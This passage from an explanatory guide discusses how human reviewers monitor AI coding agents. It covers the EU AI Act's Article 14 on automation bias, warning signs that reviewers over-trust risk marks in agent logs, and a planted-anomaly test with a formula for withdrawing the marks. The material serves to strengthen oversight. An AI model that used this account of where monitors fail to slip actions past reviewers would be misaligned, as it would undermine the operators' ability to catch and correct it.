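The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Its *Article 14* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to "remain aware" of that bias, understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

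As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) didn't change the article's wording but set its starting date at 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Many coding agents will probably fall outside the high-risk category.

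Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law puts too much of the duty on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also see difficulties in enforcing a duty to make people aware of it. The evidence on marks supports them, since knowing the program's error rate didn't stop one radiologist in Matsumoto's study from following its boxes. Article 14 doesn't require a minimum detection rate or a test with planted anomalies. Running such a test would give a provider much better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate would.

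### When to withdraw the marks

Some signs of trouble appear in ordinary use. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking the time that reviewers take, how often they disagree with the agent and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. Each of these can also have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | What may have gone wrong | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while approvals stay level | Reviewers skip the unmarked lines | The marks save time |
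| Complex logs take no longer than simple ones | Reviewers only check the marks | The display organises complex logs well |
| Reviewers object less often | They have become used to approving | The agent has improved |
| Nearly all objections concern marked actions | Reviewers add nothing to the scorer | The scorer misses very little |
| Nobody looks up details of risky actions | Reviewers have stopped questioning them | The marks already give the facts |

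These signs should prompt a new round of plants, and the results should decide. The operator needs to fix the rule for that decision before the trial, when nobody is yet attached to the display. Let wᵢ be the yearly harm expected from anomalies of kind *i* if nobody caught any, and Dᵢ the share that reviewers catch. The benefit of the marks is

B = Σ wᵢ × [Dᵢ(marks) − Dᵢ(plain)],

and the operator withdraws them if B is negative. Take the detection rates from the example trial, and suppose the expected harm is 50 for marked anomalies, 30 for unmarked ones of a familiar kind and 40 for new kinds. Then B = 13 − 6.3 − 8 = −1.3, and the marks should go, even though they raised average detection from 62% to 74%. The 40 is the least certain number here. Random checks can help estimate how often new kinds occur, but the harm they could do remains a judgment, so the operator should see whether the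 decision changes when that number is halved or doubled.

If the estimate of B is negative, it is safer to return to the plain log and repeat the test than to wait until B is significantly below zero, because waiting would keep a harmful display in use for longer. Returning to the plain log has to include removing the folding and shrinking as well as the colours. Some events justify suspending the marks immediately for the affected actions. Examples include connecting the agent to a new service, replacing the model that scores risk, and finding a serious anomaly that the display had reduced to a grey line.

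The comparison should use plain-log detection rates from before reviewers had the marks. Suppose that after a year with marks, reviewers catch only 50% of the familiar anomalies and 40% of the new ones on plain logs, down from 63% and 50%. Measured against these lower rates, B rises from −1.3 to 13.1 only because reviewers have become worse at reading plain logs; they catch no more with the marks than before. Removing all the marks at once would then lower detection further in the short run, so the operator should withhold them from a growing share of the logs while reviewers regain practice, and have a second person read the logs of any agent that can delete production data.
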